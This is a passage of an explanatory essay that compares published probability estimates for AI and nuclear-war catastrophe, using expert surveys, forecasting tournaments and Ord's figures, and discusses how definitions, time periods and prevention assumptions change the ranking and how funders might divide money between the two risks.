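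To turn these success rates into a probability of losing control, a company would have to assume that the games resemble real supervision, that the gap in ability is about right, and that one failure is enough to lose control. Physicists in 1945 had a theory of how fast burning air would lose heat, but no comparable theory exists for controlling an AI. Compton's number was also for a test that was going ahead, whereas Tegmark's assumes that somebody builds the AI. Losing control of that AI might not kill everyone. The Compton constant would be most useful for comparing AI companies, if they all calculated it the same way.

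### How RAND handled unequal evidence

For its 2024 assessment for the US government, RAND had unequal evidence about six hazards, because scientists have frequencies for eruptions and impacts but not for AI catastrophes. It reviewed the research on each hazard separately and discussed its uncertainty, without converting everything to one unit. For AI, it concentrated on how the technology could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, disrupt institutions, or leave people without control. Its main conclusion about the hazards together was that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

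Judging whether a risk is rising or falling takes much weaker evidence than estimating its probability. An analyst can be fairly sure that a danger is growing without knowing whether it is 0.1% or 10%. But the direction of change doesn't show which risk is larger, since one that doubles from 0.001% to 0.002% is still far smaller than one that stays at 5%. For some decisions that may not matter. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum argues that quantifying a risk is important only if the number affects what people do. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however large the risk is. But most measures cost money that could go to another danger, so funders still have to compare the risks.

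### Do ratios agree where probabilities don't?

People who disagree about every probability might still agree about how the risks compare. This would happen if each person's optimism or pessimism multiplied all of their answers by the same factor, because the factor would cancel in the ratio of any two answers. The four sources in the table provide a test of this idea. The outcome is extinction for the 2008 Oxford survey and the superforecasters, existential catastrophe for Ord, and the loss of 95% of humanity for Metaculus in September 2023.

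| Source | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | AI ÷ nuclear | Pathogens ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | 5% | 1% | 2% | 5 | 2 |
| Ord | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 100 | 33 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 5 | 0.14 |
| Metaculus | 3.39% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 56 | 1.2 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 26 | 17 | 330 | 20 | 250 |

The ratios vary almost as much as the probabilities do. The AI estimates differ by a factor of 26, and the ratios of AI to nuclear war differ by a factor of 20. The pathogen estimates vary much more, and dividing them by the nuclear figure hardly narrows the spread. The Oxford survey and the superforecasters agree that AI is about five times as dangerous as nuclear war, although the survey's AI figure is 13 times the superforecasters'. But they differ by a factor of 15 on the ratio of pathogens to nuclear war, so their agreement about AI could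 easily be a coincidence.

Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on ratios therefore fails for AI and nuclear war, and the later end date of Ord's estimates doesn't explain the gap. If the superforecasters' average annual risks from 2050 to 2100 continued until 2120, AI would reach about 0.52% and nuclear weapons about 0.10%, and the ratio would still be 5. Ord also estimates the risk of a broader outcome, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Taking a ratio removes the effect of a person's general tendency to worry, but not the effect of their views about a particular technology.

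### What an agreed conversion would require

No single factor converts probabilities from the superforecasters' framework to Ord's. The factor is 26 for AI, 1.4 for nuclear war, 2.3 for natural hazards and 330 for engineered pathogens.

Each of these factors also combines the effect of different definitions, which a conversion should remove, with the effect of different beliefs about the technology, which it should preserve so that readers can see how much Ord and the superforecasters disagree. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly give half of a panel Ord's wording and half the tournament's, for each technology. If the median for AI were three times as high under Ord's wording, and later panels got about the same result, three would be a usable factor for AI. If the factor were 2 in one panel and 20 in the next, no single factor would be reliable enough to use.

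Researchers would also have to repeat the exercise, since opinions about AI change quickly. They would need to publish a range with each factor, including those for the outcome, the period, the attribution rule and the assumed level of prevention.

No government, standards body or research institute appears to have adopted such a conversion. Astronomers could adopt the Palermo scale because they all study the same population of objects, accept one formula for the background rate, and can usually check a worrying score within weeks by observing the asteroid again.

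## Work through one comparison: AI and nuclear war

In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly bad, permanent loss of human power. In a 2024 study of nuclear risk, the median expert also gave a 5% chance, to a nuclear catastrophe that kills ten million people by 2045. These equal percentages don't mean that AI and nuclear war are equally dangerous, because the AI estimate is for a worse outcome and has no deadline.

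### What AI researchers answered

The AI figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Its *FAQ* lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50. About 15% of them (2,778 people) replied. AI Impacts randomly gave them different versions of the extinction question. The table shows the results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with a broader question about long-run effects in the last row.

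| What respondents estimated (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

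These answers are inconsistent. Any disaster in the second row also belongs in the first, so the second probability can't be higher, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. Perhaps the mention of losing control made a disaster easier to imagine. The last question assumes that the machines exist and covers a wider range of bad outcomes, so it should have the highest mean, but it has the lowest. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among outcomes from very good to very bad, which may have reminded them of the good ones.

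*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked the question. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they saw example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but nobody has tested that on this question.

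The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which the organisers asked an audience nearly the same question before an event on the subject. The mean answer was 50.5%. The organisers had added a condition that AI development continues unimpeded and offered ranges instead of a blank box, but the mean was probably so high mainly because people worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

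AI Impacts published its newest edition in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median for the first wording rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the combined median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also gives a median of 10%, from 1,489 answers.

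The response rate in the new edition was only 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Still, the 10% risk estimate is the more recent figure, and the two risks no longer look equal when it is used.

### What nuclear experts answered

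*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates of the probability that by 2045 "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" will kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median estimate was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 1% to 18.5%. The experts had at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree.

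Those who gave high figures pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low figures stressed deterrence and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. Some also doubted that a war would kill ten million people, because that would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

### Matching the outcome

To compare the nuclear figure with the AI one, we need the chance that a nuclear catastrophe with ten million deaths would destroy humanity's future. Williams and colleagues didn't ask for that probability, and the closest data are forecasts of nuclear extinction by 2050 from the 2022 tournament, which were 0.12% from nuclear specialists and 0.01% from superforecasters. Dividing those by the 2024 median forecasts of a catastrophe, 5% and 1%, implies that between 1% and 2.4% of such catastrophes would end in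 extinction. Applying that range to the experts' 5% gives a 0.05–0.12% chance of extinction.

AI Impacts' question also covers permanent disempowerment, which would arguably include a collapse from which the survivors never recover. There are no data on how often nuclear war would lead to such a collapse. If it is between zero and nine times as likely as extinction, the comparable nuclear figure is between 0.05% and 1.2%.

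Dividing one panel's answers by another's is risky because different panels' estimates can be inconsistent. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.83% to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) by 2050, or about 1.4% by 2045 at a constant rate. In 2024, a smaller group of superforecasters gave only 1% to a war that kills at least 10 million, which must be at least as likely because it includes every war that kills 800 million. The true conversion could therefore fall outside the 1–2.4% range.

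We can also estimate the chance that AI kills ten million people. Excluding the futures in which people lose power but survive might lower the researchers' 10% to between 2% and 9%. Then we have to add smaller disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists thought AI was about 4.5 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 as to cause extinction. The ratio for ten million deaths should be at least that large.

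A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a death toll closer to the nuclear one but doesn't help much with the comparison. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if efforts to prevent harm continue as usual. Examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so these probabilities could mostly reflect financial losses rather than deaths.

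### Matching the period

The AI question has no deadline, so we need to know how much of the risk falls before 2045. In the 2023 survey, adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents therefore seem to have placed most of the risk within the next century, but the survey doesn't show how they spread it over those years.

As a rough guide, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament placed about 8% of their AI extinction risk for this century before 2050, and the AI specialists placed 37% of theirs before then. The researchers' answers in the newest survey could support a higher share. They gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. If disaster followed soon after that point or not at all, about half of the risk would come before 2045. But when asked a question that sounds nearly the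 same, about automating every *occupation*, they gave even odds only by 2098.

A range of 5% to 50% covers these possibilities. Multiplying the researchers' 10% by this range gives 0.5–5% by 2045. This step weakens the AI estimate the most, because it turns a single number into a tenfold range.

If we assume the annual risk stays constant after 2045, the nuclear estimate of 5% over 21 years becomes about 22% over 100. Multiplying by the same 1–2.4% as before gives a 0.2–0.5% chance of extinction.

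### Matching the assumptions about prevention

Neither question told respondents how much future prevention to assume. For nuclear war, the follow-up survey by Williams and colleagues suggests that new policies hardly affect the forecast. The policy that experts thought most effective was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. They thought it would cut the risk by 25%, but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. If we treat these medians as one person's views, the risk without the network is *x* in

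5% = 0.85*x* + 0.15 × 0.75*x*

so *x* is 5.2%. Expecting the network with a 15% probability has lowered the forecast by only 0.2 percentage points.

There is no such calculation for AI. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if people don't adopt pragmatic safeguards, and five if they do. That suggests prevention matters a great deal, but we can't use it to calculate how much prevention would reduce the risk of extinction. If respondents to the AI Impacts survey ignored future prevention, and prevention would halve the risk, the lower end of the AI range drops from 0.5% to 0.25%.

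### Shared disasters and missing routes

A nuclear war that starts because of an AI error would count under both questions, since it would involve nuclear weapons and result from AI advances. Williams and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how common the experts expect such wars to be. Participants estimated the effect of a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly assess the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. The researchers told participants to consider only what the policy would cause, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments, so these figures are close to but-for estimates.

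Counting those wars under AI alone would lower the nuclear figure from 5% to about 4%. Other nuclear states might also use AI this way, and the agreement wouldn't prevent every error, so AI's share could be larger. Even if AI's share were half, the nuclear figure would fall only to 2.5%, a much smaller adjustment than the one for outcome or period.

Missing routes matter less here, because both groups judged their risk as a whole instead of adding up separate routes. The nuclear experts did also consider particular events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030. They gave it a 25% chance and said it would multiply their forecast by about 2.3. If we treat these medians as one person's views, the risk of nuclear catastrophe is about 11.5% if China invades and 2.8% if it doesn't. Thinking through many such events could have raised their overall estimates a little, since people tend to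 give higher totals when they consider a risk in parts. It could also have lowered them, since about 15% of participants said that an accidental nuclear explosion would reduce their forecast because it might frighten governments into acting.

### How much weight to give each group

The nuclear experts thought harder about their answers. The median participant, including superforecasters, spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. AI Impacts' question was one of many in an online survey, and respondents only had to enter a number. But AI Impacts' invitations described the survey vaguely so that people wouldn't choose to take part because of their views on risk. The nuclear experts knew what their survey was about and had to register their interest, and people worried about nuclear war may have been more likely to do so.

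Both groups disagreed widely among themselves. The middle half of answers spanned 17.5 percentage points for the nuclear experts and 19 for the AI researchers in 2023. The choice of average therefore matters here too. AI Impacts' newest mean, 18.3%, is nearly four times the nuclear median, but its median is only twice the nuclear median.

No adjustment can make separate estimates from AI researchers and nuclear experts equivalent to estimates from a single panel. An alternative is to use the 2022 tournament, in which the same superforecasters estimated the risks from both technologies, but those forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

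### Which risk ranks higher

Every row of the table except the first and last starts from the newest AI median of 10%. The table leaves nuclear wars triggered by AI in the nuclear column.

| Convention | AI | Nuclear war | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with the 2023 AI survey | 5% | 5% | Neither |
| As published, with the newest AI survey | 10% | 5% | AI |
| Each study's own outcome, by 2045 | 0.25–5% | 5% | Nuclear war, except at the top of the AI range |
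| At least 10 million deaths, by 2045 | 0.2–20% or more | 5% | Undetermined |
| Extinction or a similarly permanent loss, by 2045 | 0.25–5% | 0.05–1.2% | Undetermined, but probably AI |
| Extinction, over 100 years | 1–9% | 0.2–0.5% | AI |
| A tenth of humanity dead by 2050, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.73% | 1.83% | Nuclear war |

The ends of each range assume that every uncertain step went the same way, so values near them are less likely than values in the middle. AI therefore probably ranks higher in the fifth row, even though the ranges overlap. AI's lead is clearest for extinction over 100 years. If we used the 2023 median instead, the lowest AI figure in that row would be about the same as the highest nuclear figure.

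The ranges do not reflect disagreement within each group. A nuclear expert at the 75th percentile, who gave 18.5% by 2045, could easily rank nuclear war above AI in rows where the median expert wouldn't. The third row could also change depending on how risk is attributed, since moving one percentage point from nuclear war to AI would leave nuclear war at 4%, below the top of the AI range.

### From a ranking to a budget

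A funder can use the table by choosing the row that matches what they want to prevent. A funder who cares mostly about extinction this century has some reason to consider AI the larger risk, but one who wants to prevent ten million deaths by 2045 can't tell which is larger. When a row is undetermined, the choice has to depend on something else, mainly how much each project would achieve, so the money shouldn't automatically be split equally.

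Even when the ranking of the risks is clear, the choice of which to work on depends on how much the next dollar or hour of work would lower each one. The largest risk may be hard to reduce, or other funders may already have paid for the best projects.

The nuclear experts' views on policies show the difference. About 41% of them ranked ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests among the three policies they would most like governments to adopt, and 39% ranked the agreement on AI in command systems among their three. When Williams and colleagues asked where $500 million should go, support for the test ban fell to 28% and support for the AI agreement rose to 52%. The experts thought the money would raise the AI agreement's chance of adoption from 20% to 30%, but the test ban's only from 6.5% to 10%.

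These answers allow a rough estimate of what money can buy. According to the median expert, spending $500 million on the communications network would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. If the network cuts a 5% risk by a quarter, the money lowers the risk by

0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125 percentage points

Experts also estimated the network's effect directly. Their median was a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, which gives 0.085 points for the money. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the money would avert an expected 8,500 to 12,500 deaths, at $40,000 to $59,000 each. With the superforecasters' medians, the cost per death averted would be about ten times as high. A larger death toll would lower the cost in both cases.

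Neither AI survey asked what $500 million would achieve, so we can only calculate what an AI project would have to match. Under the earlier assumptions, between 1% and 24% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Spending the money on the network would therefore lower existential risk by roughly 0.001 to 0.03 percentage points. If the AI risk by 2045 is 2%, an AI project of the same cost would have to remove between 1/2,000 and 1/67 of that risk to match that reduction. AI safety experts might disagree about whether this is easy or impossible, and the answer would matter more to this decision than whether the risk is 1% or 4%.

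#### Spending in proportion to risk

Ord's rule of dividing the world's budget in proportion to each risk avoids this question by assuming the risks are equally tractable, which his critics dispute. Even if that assumption is right, the rule works only if returns diminish in a particular way.

Let *p* be the size of a risk and *x* the spending on it. Suppose spending lowers the risk by an amount proportional to *p* × ln *x*, so that each doubling of the budget buys the same reduction. One more dollar then lowers the risk in proportion to *p* ÷ *x*. The best division of money makes this effect equal for both risks, so a risk twice as large gets twice the money, which matches the rule. If the reduction is proportional to *p* × √*x* instead, one more dollar lowers the risk in proportion to *p* ÷ √*x*, and the larger risk should get four times as much. If returns don't diminish at all, the larger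 risk should get all the money. Nobody has measured which of these assumptions is closest to the truth for AI or nuclear war.

Even where the rule is right, it applies to the world's total spending, not to one funder's. Suppose the world already spends $3 billion on a 10% risk and $1 billion on a 5% risk. Under the rule, spending should be two to one, but it is three to one, so the next dollar should go to the smaller risk.

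The rule's result also depends on which row of the table a funder uses. For extinction over 100 years, the rule would give nuclear war between about 2% and a third of the money spent on the two risks. For extinction or a similarly permanent loss by 2045, nuclear war's share could be from 1% to more than 80%.

Some spending decisions don't require ranking the risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* models a planner acting on behalf of humanity and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify large investments in AI safety. This supports spending more on AI safety than people do now, but it doesn't show that the money should come from nuclear security, where a small chance of an enormous loss could justify more spending for the same reason.

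#### How forecasters divided the money

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. But in the follow-up survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. Hadshar reports that AI came first in every other case, including when participants divided the time of 100 new researchers.

The superforecasters may have seen AI as underfunded, but the wording of the questions may also have affected their choices. The $10,000 was for avoiding "X-risk", or existential risk, while the $50 billion was for avoiding "catastrophic risk". The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction but less likely to cause a smaller catastrophe, so each choice fits the kind of risk named in the question. Wording can't fully explain the choices, because the superforecasters had put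 AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament.

The shares also don't show how much better participants thought their first choice was. An extra $10,000 is too little to use up the best opportunities in any of these fields, so someone who only wanted the largest expected reduction in risk would give all of it to one field. Elga and colleagues found in their experiments that people often spread money more evenly than that. An average share of 40% for AI could mean that every participant gave it 40%, or that 40% of them gave it everything.
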